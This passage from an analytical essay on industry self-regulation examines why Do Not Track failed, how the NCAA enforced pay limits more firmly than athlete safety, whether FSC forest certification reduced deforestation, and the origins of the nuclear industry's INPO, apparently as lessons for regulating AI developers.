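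In July 2013 the working group's chairs rejected the advertisers' draft as the basis for a standard, and in September the DAA withdrew. In its letter, reported by Pfeifle for a privacy professionals' association, the DAA said the group could no longer produce a workable solution. The group continued without the DAA for more than five years. W3C closed it in January 2019 because, according to the official notice (Jia 2019), "adoption has not proceeded".

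### Was the trouble the word "track"?

At the first workshop, in April 2011, the organisers asked participants to hum for the definition of tracking they preferred. The hums split fairly evenly among three options. By March 2014 the working group had held 105 teleconferences, usually 90 minutes each, but Tene and Hughes reported that it still had not defined the term.

The dispute was about substance as well as wording. According to W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), the advertisers' definition would have covered only the list of sites and pages a person had visited. A company could use those addresses to score the person's interests, then delete the addresses and keep the scores. Shane Wiley of Yahoo gave the example of a cookie numbered 1234 with a score of 4 for off-road vehicles and 14 for buying flowers. The company could show that person flower advertisements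 even if Do Not Track was on.

The industry was not united behind the advertisers' version. Privacy advocates objected to it, but so did Apple and an association of online publishers, which warned that people who had turned on the signal would not expect targeted ads.

The lack of a definition of tracking does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because adoption did not pick up once there was one. The final specification defines tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across different contexts, such as unrelated companies' sites, and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context it came from. W3C still reported too little use of the system to justify going further, and no sign that browsers or advertising companies planned to support it. An earlier agreement might have done better, because the main advertising groups were still taking part in the negotiations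 in 2012.

### Did Microsoft kill it?

Everyone Tene and Hughes interviewed, on both the privacy and industry sides, pointed to Microsoft's decision to turn the signal on by default as the disaster. One participant said Microsoft had spent a year in the group agreeing that the signal should be off by default, then reversed its position to gain an advantage over Google.

Advertisers minded so much because they expected far more people to send the Do Not Track signal than had used the industry's own opt-out. By April 2013 fewer than 2 million people, in a country of more than 300 million, had used the opt-out. That July Zaneis told the working group that 20 to 25 per cent of users were sending the signal and that he expected the share to approach 50 per cent soon. Wiley thought it might eventually exceed 80 per cent.

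An opt-out costs the industry little if almost nobody uses it. Suppose an ad network earns $10 a year from each of 1,000 users, and would earn only $6 from a user it could not target. If seven users opt out, roughly the rate for the industry's own scheme, the network loses $28 out of $10,000. At 25 per cent it loses $1,000, and at 50 per cent $2,000. Zaneis said the industry had at first been willing to treat the signal as an opt-out, but that at these higher rates this was "no longer tenable".

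The default setting and the money at stake are therefore largely the same explanation. It explains well why the talks collapsed when they did, but it doesn't show that Microsoft wrecked a strong agreement. Zaneis had set out the limits of the White House pledge three months before Microsoft's announcement. If the talks had succeeded, they would probably have let users refuse targeted ads while most data collection continued.

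The default also can't explain why sites still didn't adopt the signal after the final specification forbade general-purpose browsers to send it unless the user had chosen it. Advertisers could reply that this rule was unenforceable because sites had no reliable way to tell a deliberate choice from an automatic one. Mozilla had needed only 13 lines of code to add the signal, and antivirus programs or wireless routers could insert it without asking anyone. The objection is fair, but it would also apply to any later signal of the same kind.

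### Who could have made sites obey?

The White House called the advertisers' pledge enforceable by the FTC, which was true in the narrow sense that the FTC can act against a company that deceives the public by breaking its own promise, as it did with the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*. But companies that had promised nothing could ignore the signal. Once the DAA allowed it, companies that had promised to follow its code could also ignore the signal from Internet Explorer.

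In March 2012 the FTC said a Do Not Track system should cover every company that tracked people, be enforceable, and stop most data collection as well as targeted ads. The FTC had no legal authority to impose those terms, so it was at best a partial backstop for self-regulation.

The browser makers had more power, because they could block ad networks' cookies instead of asking the networks not to track users. In February 2013 Mozilla said that Firefox would block these cookies by default. Tene and Hughes count the announcement as another blow to the talks, but Mayer told them that advertisers hinted at concessions when browser companies looked ready to use such measures. This is some evidence that a credible threat to block cookies would have worked better than more meetings. But Google and Microsoft sold advertising as well as making browsers, so they had reasons not to press too hard.

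A new law was the other possible source of pressure. Doty reports in *Web Tracking and User Privacy Workshop* that by the spring of 2011 legislators had proposed Do Not Track bills in Congress and in the states. But when the White House asked for a general privacy law in February 2012, Next TV wrote that Congress was unlikely to pass one before that year's elections. Advertisers who had joined the talks to prevent a law then had less to fear. Tene and Hughes point out that with no regulation in place, the industry lost nothing by delaying.

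The timing only moderately supports this explanation. More advertising representatives joined the group in autumn 2012, after quick legislation had become less likely, and the threat of a law did not obviously change just before the DAA left. The threat better explains why advertisers joined the talks than when they left.

### The schemes that came before

Attempts to protect privacy through industry self-regulation predate Do Not Track. World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures* traces five American schemes that the industry set up around 2000, mostly while the FTC or Congress was showing interest in privacy.

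| Scheme | Started | Members | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group | 1997 | 14 companies that sold information about people | Closed in 2001 |
| Online Privacy Alliance | 1998 | More than 60 companies and associations | Little sign of activity after 2001 |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | 1998 | 244 companies by 2000 | Stopped taking applications in 2007 |
| Network Advertising Initiative | 1999 | 12 at first, 2 by 2002 | Revised its rules in 2008 |
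| Privacy Leadership Initiative | 2000 | Large firms, including IBM, Ford and AT&T | Handed over its work in 2002 |

The World Privacy Forum, which campaigns for stronger privacy protection, concludes that companies lost interest in self-regulation as the threat of regulation passed. Its argument is strong for the Individual Reference Services Group, which said when it closed that a financial privacy law had made the group unnecessary. The law was almost two years old by then and did not regulate the group's members.

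For most of the other schemes, the evidence is that they faded at about the same time as the threat of regulation. But the dot-com crash came in those years too, and it would have reduced the membership of an internet trade group regardless of what regulators did. The Network Advertising Initiative provides stronger evidence because its membership also recovered. Several companies joined or said they would in 2007, when the FTC scheduled a new meeting on behavioural advertising. This evidence is still imperfect, because the initiative had already attracted members by letting them join as associates, who did not have to comply fully with its rules.

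BBBOnline had the strictest scheme of the five. It checked companies' practices, heard complaints and published statistics about them, but only a tiny fraction of websites joined. The World Privacy Forum suspects that its strict requirements put companies off, as one would expect when joining is voluntary.

W3C had a closer precedent. In 2002 it published P3P, a code in which sites could describe their privacy policies so that browsers could compare them with the user's preferences. Internet Explorer was the only major browser to adopt it. The browser did block cookies from sites that failed to post an acceptable code, but nobody checked whether the codes were true. Thousands of sites posted false codes that got their cookies past the blocking, according to research that Tene and Hughes cite.

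### A similar signal with a law behind it

Global Privacy Control is close to a repeat of Do Not Track with legal enforcement added. Like Do Not Track, it is a short signal that a browser or add-on sends with each request. But California's privacy law requires the companies it covers to treat the signal as an instruction not to sell the user's personal information or share it for advertising based on activity across different sites. Colorado and several other states have similar rules.

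California has used this power. Its attorney general accused Sephora, a cosmetics retailer, of ignoring the signal, among other violations, and Sephora paid a penalty to settle the case. The state's privacy agency later fined Tractor Supply, a farm and garden retailer, partly for the same failure. Ordinary users of Do Not Track could do little to check whether a company complied, but investigators can turn the signal on, watch whether the browser still passes data to advertising companies, and demand the company's records.

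The cases also show that some large companies did not comply even when the law required it. Another obstacle is that few people will send a signal if they first have to find and install an add-on. A further California law, AB 566, will require browser makers to build in a setting for it, which was voluntary under Do Not Track.

The comparison with Global Privacy Control shows that companies can be penalized for ignoring a signal of this kind, and that the technology didn't prevent such penalties for Do Not Track. It doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement, because other things changed as well. Legislators defined the terms that the W3C group had argued over for years. Global Privacy Control also restricts companies less, since they can still collect data on their own sites and use it there. The advertising business had changed too, partly because some browsers had begun to block tracking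 cookies.

A cleaner test would be to send the same signal to the same websites from states with and without a binding law, so that only the law differed. Even this test could understate the law's effect, because a company may find it cheaper to obey the signal everywhere than to work out which visitors are in California.

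## What did the NCAA achieve by governing college sport itself?

The NCAA can ban a college from championships, and it once shut down a university's football team for a season, whereas nobody could punish a website that ignored Do Not Track. The NCAA began as a response to the deaths of football players.

### Deaths on the field

In late November 1905, a newspaper telegraphed President Theodore Roosevelt that 19 football players had died that season and 137 had been seriously injured, according to the Chicago Daily Tribune's *Football Year's Death Harvest* (1905). American Heritage (1988) puts the year's deaths at 23, only a few of them in games between colleges.

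Roosevelt had already called representatives of Harvard, Yale and Princeton to the White House in October and got them to sign a pledge against brutality, but the pledge changed little. The historian John Watterson, in *Tiny Maxwell and the Crisis of 1905*, calls the popular story that Roosevelt threatened to abolish football a myth and notes that the president had no authority to do it. The more serious threat came from the colleges. Columbia dropped football, and a meeting of college leaders in New York came within one vote of resolving to abolish the game as then played. At the end of December, delegates from more than 60 colleges met and founded the association that became the NCAA.

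The NCAA's representatives joined the existing rules committee, and together they tried to break up the massed charges that hurt many players. They legalised the forward pass and made teams gain ten yards instead of five in three attempts. Deaths fell to 14, 15 and 10 over the next three seasons, then rose in 1909. The committee responded by banning players from pushing the ball carrier or linking arms.

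These figures can't show that the new rules saved lives. By the Tribune's count, 45 players died in the five years before 1905, or nine a year, and none of the three seasons after the reform had fewer deaths than that. The fall from 1905 could therefore be regression to the mean. The counts also don't account for the number of people playing, and they are unreliable. In 1910 the rules committee examined a tally that listed two deaths on college teams in the previous season, while a newspaper survey had counted ten. The committee found the data for earlier years too incomplete to compare, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Meeting on football rules* (1910).

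### From playing rules to pay rules

At first, conferences and individual colleges decided who could play, and the NCAA had no say, according to Football Archaeology's *Today's Tidbit... The Year of Living Seniorlessly*. The NCAA promoted amateurism, meaning limits on what athletes may receive, but left members to enforce those limits themselves, and many didn't.

In 1948 the NCAA adopted the Sanity Code, which allowed colleges to help athletes with tuition, mainly if they were poor, but not to pay them for playing. The only penalty was expulsion, which needed a two-thirds vote of the members. In 1950 members voted 111 to 93 in favour of expelling seven colleges, but that was only 54 per cent, so all seven stayed. The NCAA dropped the code the next year. Delegates were probably reluctant to expel colleges they played against, especially if their own college might be next.

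The NCAA then built an enforcement system with investigators and a range of penalties. In 1952 it asked members not to play the University of Kentucky's basketball team, which had to cancel its whole season. The members could enforce this penalty themselves because a team cannot play without opponents.

In 1956 the NCAA allowed full athletic scholarships regardless of financial need, which the Sanity Code had tried to prevent. From then on, amateurs were athletes who accepted only what the NCAA's members had agreed to give them.

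### Two scandals

The NCAA used these powers most harshly against Southern Methodist University in Dallas. Investigators found that a wealthy supporter had paid 13 football players about $61,000 while the university was already on probation for similar payments, and that staff knew. In February 1987 the NCAA cancelled the team's 1987 season and its 1988 home games, and the university cancelled the remaining 1988 games. The team had one winning season in the two decades after it returned. The NCAA has not cancelled a major football team's season since.

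At the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, one department ran courses for 18 years that had no classes and little or no teaching. Students only had to hand in a paper, which an administrator graded generously. More than 3,000 students took the courses, and athletes made up nearly half of the enrolments. In October 2017 an NCAA panel decided not to penalise the university. It said it could not conclude that the university had broken the association's rules, because the courses were open to every student and members had left each college to judge the quality of its own teaching.

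These are extreme cases, chosen because they are famous, and the panel may well have read the rules correctly. But the members wrote those rules, and they gave the association power to investigate payments to players but not their own teaching, even though athletes were supposed to get an education instead of pay.

### Was the NCAA a cartel?

Many economists regard the NCAA as a cartel, a group of competitors who agree on a price. Here the price is what colleges give athletes. Suppose a quarterback would bring any of ten colleges $1 million. If they bid freely, the offers should rise towards $1 million. If they all agree to offer only a $50,000 scholarship, the college that signs him keeps $950,000. But any of them could secretly add another $50,000, win him, and still keep $900,000. The colleges therefore need investigators to enforce the agreement, and each has a strong motive to report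 a rival that pays more.

The evidence on pay strongly supports this view. When the Supreme Court considered the NCAA's pay limits in 2021, the NCAA did not dispute that they held down what athletes received. In *Who Profits from Amateurism?*, Garthwaite, Keener and colleagues (2020) estimated that players received less than 7 per cent of the revenue from football and men's basketball through scholarships and living stipends, compared with about half in professional leagues.

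The rise in pay after the limits loosened supports the same conclusion. A top football team could once give 85 scholarships, worth less than $8 million even at $90,000 each. Football payrolls can now exceed $40 million, according to KSL's *Senate nears vote on college sports bill*. That comparison covers only the richest teams, and it overstates the change because some players were already taking money in secret. Supporters may also be bidding more for players than those players will bring in as revenue.

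The evidence that the enforcement served the cartel is weaker. In a 1992 book on the NCAA, the economists Arthur Fleisher, Brian Goff and Robert Tollison reported that football teams whose results varied more from year to year were more likely to be punished. They inferred that established winners used enforcement against upstarts. But a team that starts paying players probably improves suddenly, so an honest investigator would also investigate such teams.

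The NCAA has replied that fans value college sport because the players are students, not professionals, and that football money pays for sports that earn nothing. The second point has some merit. Most athletic departments run deficits, according to Higher Ed Dive's *House Republicans scramble to vote on college sports bill*, so colleges were not simply pocketing the savings. But a department can run a deficit because it spends football income on things other than those sports, including coaches. In 2025, 47 college coaches earned at least $5 million, and the highest-paid earned $13.2 million. The NCAA also once capped some junior coaches' pay at $16,000 a year, but the coaches sued and won in the 1990s.

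### How well did it protect athletes?

A college may lose games if a rival pays its players, but it loses nothing if a rival's player dies in training. DeMarzo and colleagues' model of self-regulation would therefore predict that the NCAA worked harder to stop payments than to keep players safe.

The NCAA's safety record does include one apparent success. Sickle cell trait is an inherited blood condition that is usually harmless but can kill during extreme exertion. In 2010, after a lawsuit by the family of a player who died in 2006, the NCAA began requiring top-level athletes to be tested for the trait, show an earlier result or sign a waiver. *Annual Survey of Football Injury Research* (Kucera, Colgate and Cantu, 2026) reports that deaths linked to the trait among football players at that level fell by 89 per cent between 2000–09 and 2010–20. The numbers are small, and new medical advice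 appeared around the same time. College football as a whole has had five such deaths since 2010, three of them after 2020.

The record on collisions is harder to read. In 1976 football's rule-makers banned players from making first contact with the head when blocking or tackling, and two years later the NCAA adopted a helmet standard. Kucera and colleagues credit both with saving lives, and their counts of deaths from blows and tackles look encouraging at first:

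| Period | College deaths | School deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1975 | 19 | 164 |
| 1976–1985 | 7 | 64 |

But 17 of the 19 college deaths came before 1973, and school deaths had also fallen sharply before the ban. Something else had already made the game safer, though the new rules may have kept deaths from rising again.

By the 2000s few college football players were dying from collisions. Anderson (2017), in *NCAA Football Off-Season Training*, counted 33 deaths among NCAA football players since 2000, 27 of them from causes other than collisions, and blamed excessive training. CBS Sports' *The unregulated world of strength coaches and college football's killing season* reported that more players had died in February conditioning sessions than in 16 years of games and ordinary practices combined. Boden, Fine and colleagues (2020), in *Nontraumatic Exertional Fatalities in Football Players,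 Part 2*, found that the rate of deaths from exertion in school and college football had not changed since the 1960s.

Colleges could do a lot to prevent football players from dying during workouts, since their own staff design the workouts. The NCAA requires strength coaches to hold a certificate, but experts told CBS Sports that the requirement was far too loose. An HBO investigation found that nobody had disciplined a strength coach over any of 30 such deaths, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *30 NCAA Football Players Have Died During Workouts Since 2000, HBO Reveals*.

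The NCAA left most of the work on concussion to its members. *Concussion management in US college football* reports that since 2010 the NCAA has required each college to have its own plan, which must include yearly lessons for athletes and a statement in which they accept their role in reporting symptoms. This approach relies on players to report an injury even though they may lose their place in the team.

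College football also banned "targeting", or hitting an opponent with the top of the helmet. *Evaluating the Use of In-Game Rule Changes as a Primary Prevention Approach* reports one study's finding that the concussion rate rose by 34 per cent after the ban, but fell by 40 per cent after a similar rule in the professional league. Doctors and players were becoming more alert to concussions and may simply have reported more of them, so the rise doesn't prove that the college rule failed.

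The NCAA helps fund the centre that counts football deaths, and in 2014 it began a $30 million concussion study with the Defense Department. Since 2015 it has required colleges to report catastrophic injuries, but Kucera and colleagues note that researchers cannot use those reports.

The NCAA has been much less willing to accept responsibility for enforcing safety than for enforcing its rules against paying players. In 2013, responding to a lawsuit over a player who died of a head injury, it denied that it had a legal duty to protect athletes. It has never cancelled a football programme's season over a training death, though it cancelled Southern Methodist's over $61,000 in payments to players.

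### How the courts took the model apart

Athletes had little say in the NCAA's rules, so those who objected went to court. But the NCAA's first big defeat there came when two of its own members, the universities of Oklahoma and Georgia, sued over its limit on how many football games each college could show on television. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the limit broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict output or fix prices. The court also praised amateurism, and the NCAA relied on that passage for decades to defend its limits on athletes' pay.

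That defence failed in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021). The justices ruled unanimously that the NCAA could not limit education-related benefits such as computers and paid internships. The ruling did not cover salaries, but it made clear that the pay rules had no special protection from antitrust law. Nine days later, with several state laws about to take effect, the NCAA stopped punishing athletes for selling the use of their name, image and likeness (NIL), for example in advertisements.

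A settlement in *House v. NCAA*, which a judge approved in June 2025, ended what remained of the old model. The NCAA and the biggest conferences agreed to pay about $2.8 billion to current and former athletes, and colleges could now pay players directly. The settlement still limits what each college can pay its players, but the cap is much higher than before, at $20.5 million in the first year, according to Mondaq's *Name, Image, And Likeness (NIL) Compliance Alert For Higher Education* (2026).

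### A new body to police the cap

Under the settlement, the new College Sports Commission enforces the limit. It also reviews athletes' outside deals worth more than $600, because a supporter could easily disguise a salary as an advertising contract. A deal with someone linked to the college must have a real business purpose and pay a normal market rate.

In roughly its first six months, the Commission cleared 17,321 deals worth $127 million and refused 524 worth $15 million, according to On3's *College Sports Commission* (2026). The refused deals made up 3 per cent of the total number but more than 10 per cent of the money, as one would expect if some of the larger contracts were disguised salaries. Athletes could revise and resubmit some of the refused deals. In July and August 2026 alone, the Commission cleared $227 million, an increase that Associated Press' *In a major increase, CSC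 clears more than $227M worth of NIL* (2026) attributes largely to a simpler process and more staff. The Commission now has 29 full-time employees, 12 of whom only review deals.

The Commission's authority is weaker than those figures suggest. In November 2025 it asked the 68 universities in the four richest conferences to sign a contract accepting its decisions. WTOP News' *White House, Olympic leaders lend support to SCORE Act* (2025) reports that the contract needed every university's signature and that the Texas attorney general told universities in the state to refuse. Other attorneys general objected that a university could lose its conference income if a state official or an athlete sued over the Commission's rules. Mondaq's *Another Open Question In NIL Enforcement* (2026) reports that the deadline passed without enough signatures.

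The Commission went ahead anyway. It now interviews witnesses and demands documents itself instead of relying on colleges to investigate themselves, according to Mondaq's *The CSC Is Investigating* (2026). Some colleges have received warning letters. In October it was questioning five to ten colleges about possible breaches of the cap, although Pells (2026) cautions in *College watchdog eyeing possible NIL violations at between 5-10 Power Four schools* that these were not necessarily full investigations.

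### Asking Congress for protection

After losing in court, the NCAA lobbied Congress for protection from antitrust law, federal rules that would override state laws on athletes' pay, and a ban on treating athletes as employees. The Protect College Sports Act, which the Senate passed by 77 votes to 22 on 28 September 2026, would grant the first two. National Law Review's *Senate Passes Protect College Sports Act, Teeing Up Federal Rules for NIL* (2026) explains that colleges could not be sued under antitrust law for enforcing the Act's limits on pay, transfers and eligibility. The Act would keep the settlement's cap but let colleges spend up to $22.5 million more a year to retain players, and another $5 million on sports that make no money.

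As of 5 December the House had not voted. Saunders (2026), in *The Senate's PCSA Gets a House Vote Next Week*, reports that House leaders have scheduled a vote on the Senate's text for the following week, and puts the bill's chances at only 10 to 15 per cent. The bill dies if it has not become law by 3 January.

Supporters of the bill argue that constant lawsuits have left college sport without workable rules, and that colleges will cut Olympic sports to pay football players. Boston 25 News' *Senate passes bipartisan bill to reshape college sports industry* (2026) reports that Senator Cory Booker, an opponent, called it a bill for "the control and power of the NCAA and member institutions". Boston 25 News' *Election over, the clock starts ticking again on landmark college sports bill* reports that Athletes.org, a players' group, would prefer collective bargaining. Professional leagues also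 cap pay, but they can do so lawfully because they negotiate the cap with a players' union.

A September draft of the bill, Senate Legislative Counsel's *Protect College Sports Act of 2026* (2026), also has sections that would benefit athletes, on medical coverage, safety standards and seats on governing boards. The NCAA could have made much stricter safety rules decades ago and enforced them with the same investigators and penalties it used against payments. Its enforcement was strong, but the colleges decided what to enforce, and they mostly used it to protect themselves from one another.

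## Has certification protected forests?

The NCAA's member colleges wrote rules that mostly protected one another. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) tries to avoid that problem by giving environmental, social and business members a third of the votes each, so business can't pass a rule alone. Environmental groups and some timber businesses founded the FSC in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a forest treaty at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. *‘Glocalizing’ land-use and forest governance in the tropics* describes the FSC label as an alternative to boycotts of forest products.

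### From the forest to the label

A forest owner who wants the label hires an FSC-accredited auditing firm. The auditor checks the forest against ten principles, which cover topics such as wildlife, workers' rights and the rights of indigenous people. A certificate lasts five years. The auditor returns every year and can withdraw the certificate if the owner doesn't fix faults quickly (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter 2015, *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*). Sawmills, manufacturers and traders need their own certificates so that a shop can trace its wood back to a certified forest.

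A forest's owner pays for the audit and hopes to recover the cost from buyers who pay more for certified wood or refuse to buy anything else. In Mexico, the income from these buyers may not have been enough to keep forests certified. At least 100 forests there had earned FSC certificates since 1996, many with encouragement from the government and foreign donors, but only 48 still held one by about 2015.

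### Two labels in competition

The American paper industry's trade association started a rival scheme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), in the mid-1990s. At first companies reported on their own compliance. Environmental groups attacked the scheme as a cover for ordinary logging, and large retailers began to ask for FSC wood. The SFI then added outside audits and a product label, and handed control to a separate board that included people from outside the industry.

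The FSC at first reserved its label for products made entirely from certified wood, which excluded most paper mills because they pulp wood from many forests at once. It has since loosened this rule to let manufacturers mix certified wood with some kinds of uncertified wood. Competition from the SFI probably made the change more urgent, though even without it the FSC would have struggled to supply paper mills.

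The upward pressure is better documented in Chile, where timber companies were replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations. Their trade association and several semi-official agencies developed a label called CERTFOR without environmental groups. Early outside assessments found that it protected natural forest only weakly, but the final rules set clear limits on clearing it. Heilmayr and Lambin (2016), in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, think competition from the FSC may be why. Chile's two largest timber companies backed CERTFOR at first. Campaigners kept criticising it, and advertised in the New York Times to urge Americans to buy Chilean wood only if it had the FSC label. Both companies later sought FSC certification too.

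Competition raised standards in Chile because campaigners told buyers which label to trust. If buyers accept either label, a company has good reason to choose the cheaper one. AI developers would have the same reason if they could choose between private regulators. In North America, the FSC covered about 60 million hectares in 2023. Labels recognised by the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), an international federation that includes the SFI, covered 164 million (Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer, 2026, *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection*). Some forests are certified under both.

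There is little good evidence on whether the SFI changed how companies log. Blackman and colleagues mention a Texas study in which recommended logging practices were more common when the timber went to an SFI-certified mill. In another American study, landowners with either label did more for wildlife than those without a label. But neither study accounted for the possibility that careful owners were more likely to join.

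### What happened to the trees?

Satellite images let researchers measure clearing without relying on owners or auditors, but researchers still have to account for selection effects. The better studies match certified forests with uncertified ones of similar size, slope and distance from a city, then compare how clearing changed in the two groups after certification began.

Blackman and colleagues followed 64 certified Mexican forests and 2,946 uncertified ones from 2001 to 2012 and found no evidence that certification reduced clearing. Their main estimates were increases of 18 to 33 per cent, but none was statistically distinguishable from zero. A revised version of the study appeared in a journal in 2018.

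The Mexican result is weaker evidence against certification than it may seem. In the matched sample, the margin of error runs from roughly a quarter less clearing with certification to four-fifths more, so the study could have missed a useful effect. The forests were also losing only about 0.1 per cent of their area a year, so there was little clearing for certification to prevent.

The study of Indonesia is more favourable to certification. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, compared 67 villages in four FSC-certified logging concessions on Borneo with 33 similar villages in uncertified concessions. They report that certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, with a margin of error ranging from a slight increase to an 11-point reduction.

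There is also a problem with how they measured the change. They gave each village a score:

score = (forest cover in 2000 − cover in 2006) − (cover in 2006 − cover in 2008)

The score is meant to show whether forest loss slowed after certification, which came in about 2006 for most of the concessions. But it subtracts the loss in a two-year second period from the loss in a six-year first period, so a village that loses forest faster scores higher even if its rate of loss never changes. A village that lost 3 points of cover every year would score 18 − 6 = 12, and one that lost 2 points every year would score 12 − 4 = 8. If the first village were certified, certification would appear to have a 4-point benefit, even though loss had not slowed in either village. Matching reduces this risk only if it pairs villages that were already losing forest at similar rates, and the researchers did not match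 on earlier forest loss.

Miteva and colleagues also found that leaders of certified villages reported less air pollution and fewer respiratory infections. Certified villages had about 4 square kilometres more forest along the edges of gaps, which suggests that companies were felling selected trees instead of clearing whole areas.

Chile offers the strongest evidence of a benefit, partly because there was so much clearing to reduce. The companies in Heilmayr and Lambin's sample turned 38 per cent of their natural forest into plantations between 1986 and 2011. Besides the FSC and CERTFOR, the study covers a 2003 agreement in which companies promised campaigners to stop clearing natural forest. The retailer Home Depot had helped bring the two sides together.

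Before 2001, the average property was converting 2.35 per cent of its natural forest a year. Taken together, the three schemes cut the yearly rate of conversion by 2 to 23 per cent. The table shows the results for properties in only one scheme.

| Scheme | Who shaped the rules | Change in the yearly rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| FSC | Companies and environmental groups | −0.87 (± 0.37) |
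| 2003 agreement | Campaigners and companies, after a public campaign | −0.51 (± 0.30) |
| CERTFOR | The industry, without environmental groups | No clear change |

All three schemes prohibited conversion, so a cut of 23 per cent at most looks like widespread cheating, though part of the shortfall arises because the "after" period began in 2001, before the schemes had started. If the analysis allows for a company treating all its properties alike, the FSC's result remains statistically significant but the combined result does not.

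CERTFOR's poor results fit the prediction that an industry does less to protect outsiders when it writes the rules alone. But three schemes are too few to establish that, as Heilmayr and Lambin acknowledge. The companies that chose the FSC early were willing to work with environmental groups, and might have slowed their clearing even without a label.

### Why do the results differ?

The Mexican and Chilean results are more compatible than they look, since Chile's reduction of 2 to 23 per cent falls within the Mexican margin of error. Pressure from buyers may explain some of the remaining difference. Chilean companies sold to American retailers, who could switch suppliers, while in southern Mexico government agencies did much to promote certification. But forest managers in northern Mexico sought certification to reach European buyers, and their forests showed no clear reduction either.

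Reviews of the wider research don't settle whether certification has protected forests. *Effectiveness and Economic Viability of Forest Certification* (Wolff and Schweinle, 2022) classed 54 per cent of results on deforestation as positive and 46 per cent as neutral. This method counts an uncertain result, such as Mexico's, as no effect, and it ignores the size of the benefits. The most recent systematic review, *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests* (Doswald, Murat and Prowse, 2025), looked for rigorous studies in developing countries but found too few on certification, and too much variety among them, to combine them into one estimate.

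Taylor and colleagues compared whole countries and found that those with more certified forest did not lose less tree cover between 2013 and 2023. Wood Central, a timber trade outlet, reports that the analysis covered 91 countries and that the researchers do not see it as a reason to abandon certification.

They are right to be cautious, because the same country comparison found no benefit from protected areas. Taylor and colleagues cite two other studies in which protected areas reduced forest loss by about 30 and 72 per cent. If the comparison missed an effect of that size, it could easily have missed one from certification. The comparison also counts felled forest as lost even if the trees will grow back.

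Tree cover may also be the wrong thing to measure in a forest where logging is legal and will continue. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (2024) used 1.3 million camera-trap photographs from 14 logging concessions in western equatorial Africa. Mammals, especially large ones such as gorillas and forest elephants, appeared more often in the FSC-certified concessions. Hunters use logging roads to reach these animals, and *Beyond unit-level certification* suggests that measures such as enforcing hunting bans explain the difference.

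Certification could plausibly help in this way even if it saved no trees, but the certified concessions may have had more wildlife to begin with. *FSC forest certification effects on biodiversity* (Matias, 2024) reviewed 57 studies and found a greater variety of plants in certified areas, while the results for mammals depended on the species.

### The main complaints about certification

Critics say that well-run forests get certified first, so the label rewards owners for what they already do. Early promoters of certification in Mexico deliberately concentrated on well-managed forests. Blackman and colleagues cite an analysis which found that most of the more than 1,000 corrections auditors demanded at 35 Mexican forests were minor and procedural.

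Advocates of certification reply that it also keeps good managers from lowering their standards. Chile is a stronger example for them, because properties in the three schemes there had been losing natural forest at 1.83 per cent a year before joining, more than twice the rate for central Chile as a whole. However, the campaign behind the 2003 agreement had targeted companies it wanted to reform, and properties with FSC certificates tended to have cleared less beforehand.

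Another complaint is that auditors depend on the owners who hire them, so a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. The FSC's safeguard is accreditation, in which another body checks the auditors. A study of 129 certified forests in 21 countries found that most corrections required changes on the ground, which suggests that auditors weren't approving whatever they saw. But the Rainforest Alliance published the study, and its own SmartWood programme had certified the forests.

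Some owners may time their clearing around audits. In the Mexican data, estimated clearing rose in the fourth year after certification and fell sharply in the fifth, just before the renewal audit. The pattern is not statistically significant, so it could be chance.

The most serious complaint is that certification is rare where clearing is worst. South America lost more tree cover to causes other than fire between 2013 and 2023 than any other region, according to Taylor and colleagues, but had only 16 million hectares of FSC-certified forest, about a quarter of North America's total. A timber label can do little about this because farming drives most deforestation. A rancher who clears forest for cattle earns money from beef, so demand for certified wood gives him little reason to stop.

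The FSC has tried to extend certification to other products. It now certifies 1.6 million hectares in Namibia, partly because Europeans want certified charcoal. But its certification still doesn't cover cattle or soy.

### A law that covers beef as well as wood

The European Union's deforestation law covers cattle, soy, palm oil, cocoa, coffee and rubber as well as wood. Companies must record where each commodity was produced and show that it was produced legally and did not come from recently cleared land (Mondaq, *EU Legislator's Amendment To The EUDR*). Penalties may include confiscation and fines of at least 4 per cent of a company's EU turnover (Nawaro, 2026, *Deforestation Regulation Officially Postponed Again*).

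The EU's deforestation law had yet to take effect at the end of October 2026, according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026). The EU has postponed it twice, most recently after complaints about the computer system and the burden on business. The National Law Review's *What to Expect on the EU Deforestation-Free Regulation in 2026* (2026) warned that a third delay could endanger the whole law. It is now due to apply to large and medium-sized companies and small timber firms from 30 December 2026, and to other small firms from June 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Key products excluded as EU rewrites deforestation law ahead of 2026 rollout*.

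Companies can use a certificate as evidence when they assess the risk that their wood came from cleared land, but the law still requires them to make their own checks. Owners with good audit records may find it easier to comply, which would make certification more valuable. But some buyers may have paid for certified wood mainly to avoid links to deforestation, and they may see less reason to do so once every supplier has to prove that its wood didn't come from cleared land. The labels would then have to attract buyers by covering what the law doesn't, such as protecting gorillas from hunters.

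## Did peer inspection make American nuclear plants safer?

American nuclear operators founded their self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979. No law requires them to belong, but every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has been a member since. Unlike a forest owner, who can still sell wood after giving up certification, a power company that left INPO might struggle to insure its reactors.

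### Why each operator feared the worst plant

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The industry soon began to question how it chose and trained its operators, according to an early account from the National Academies. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny investigated the accident and influenced the industry's decision to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

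The title of Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how the operators saw their position. They realised that their reputations were so closely tied that an accident at any one plant could lead to the closure of all of them.

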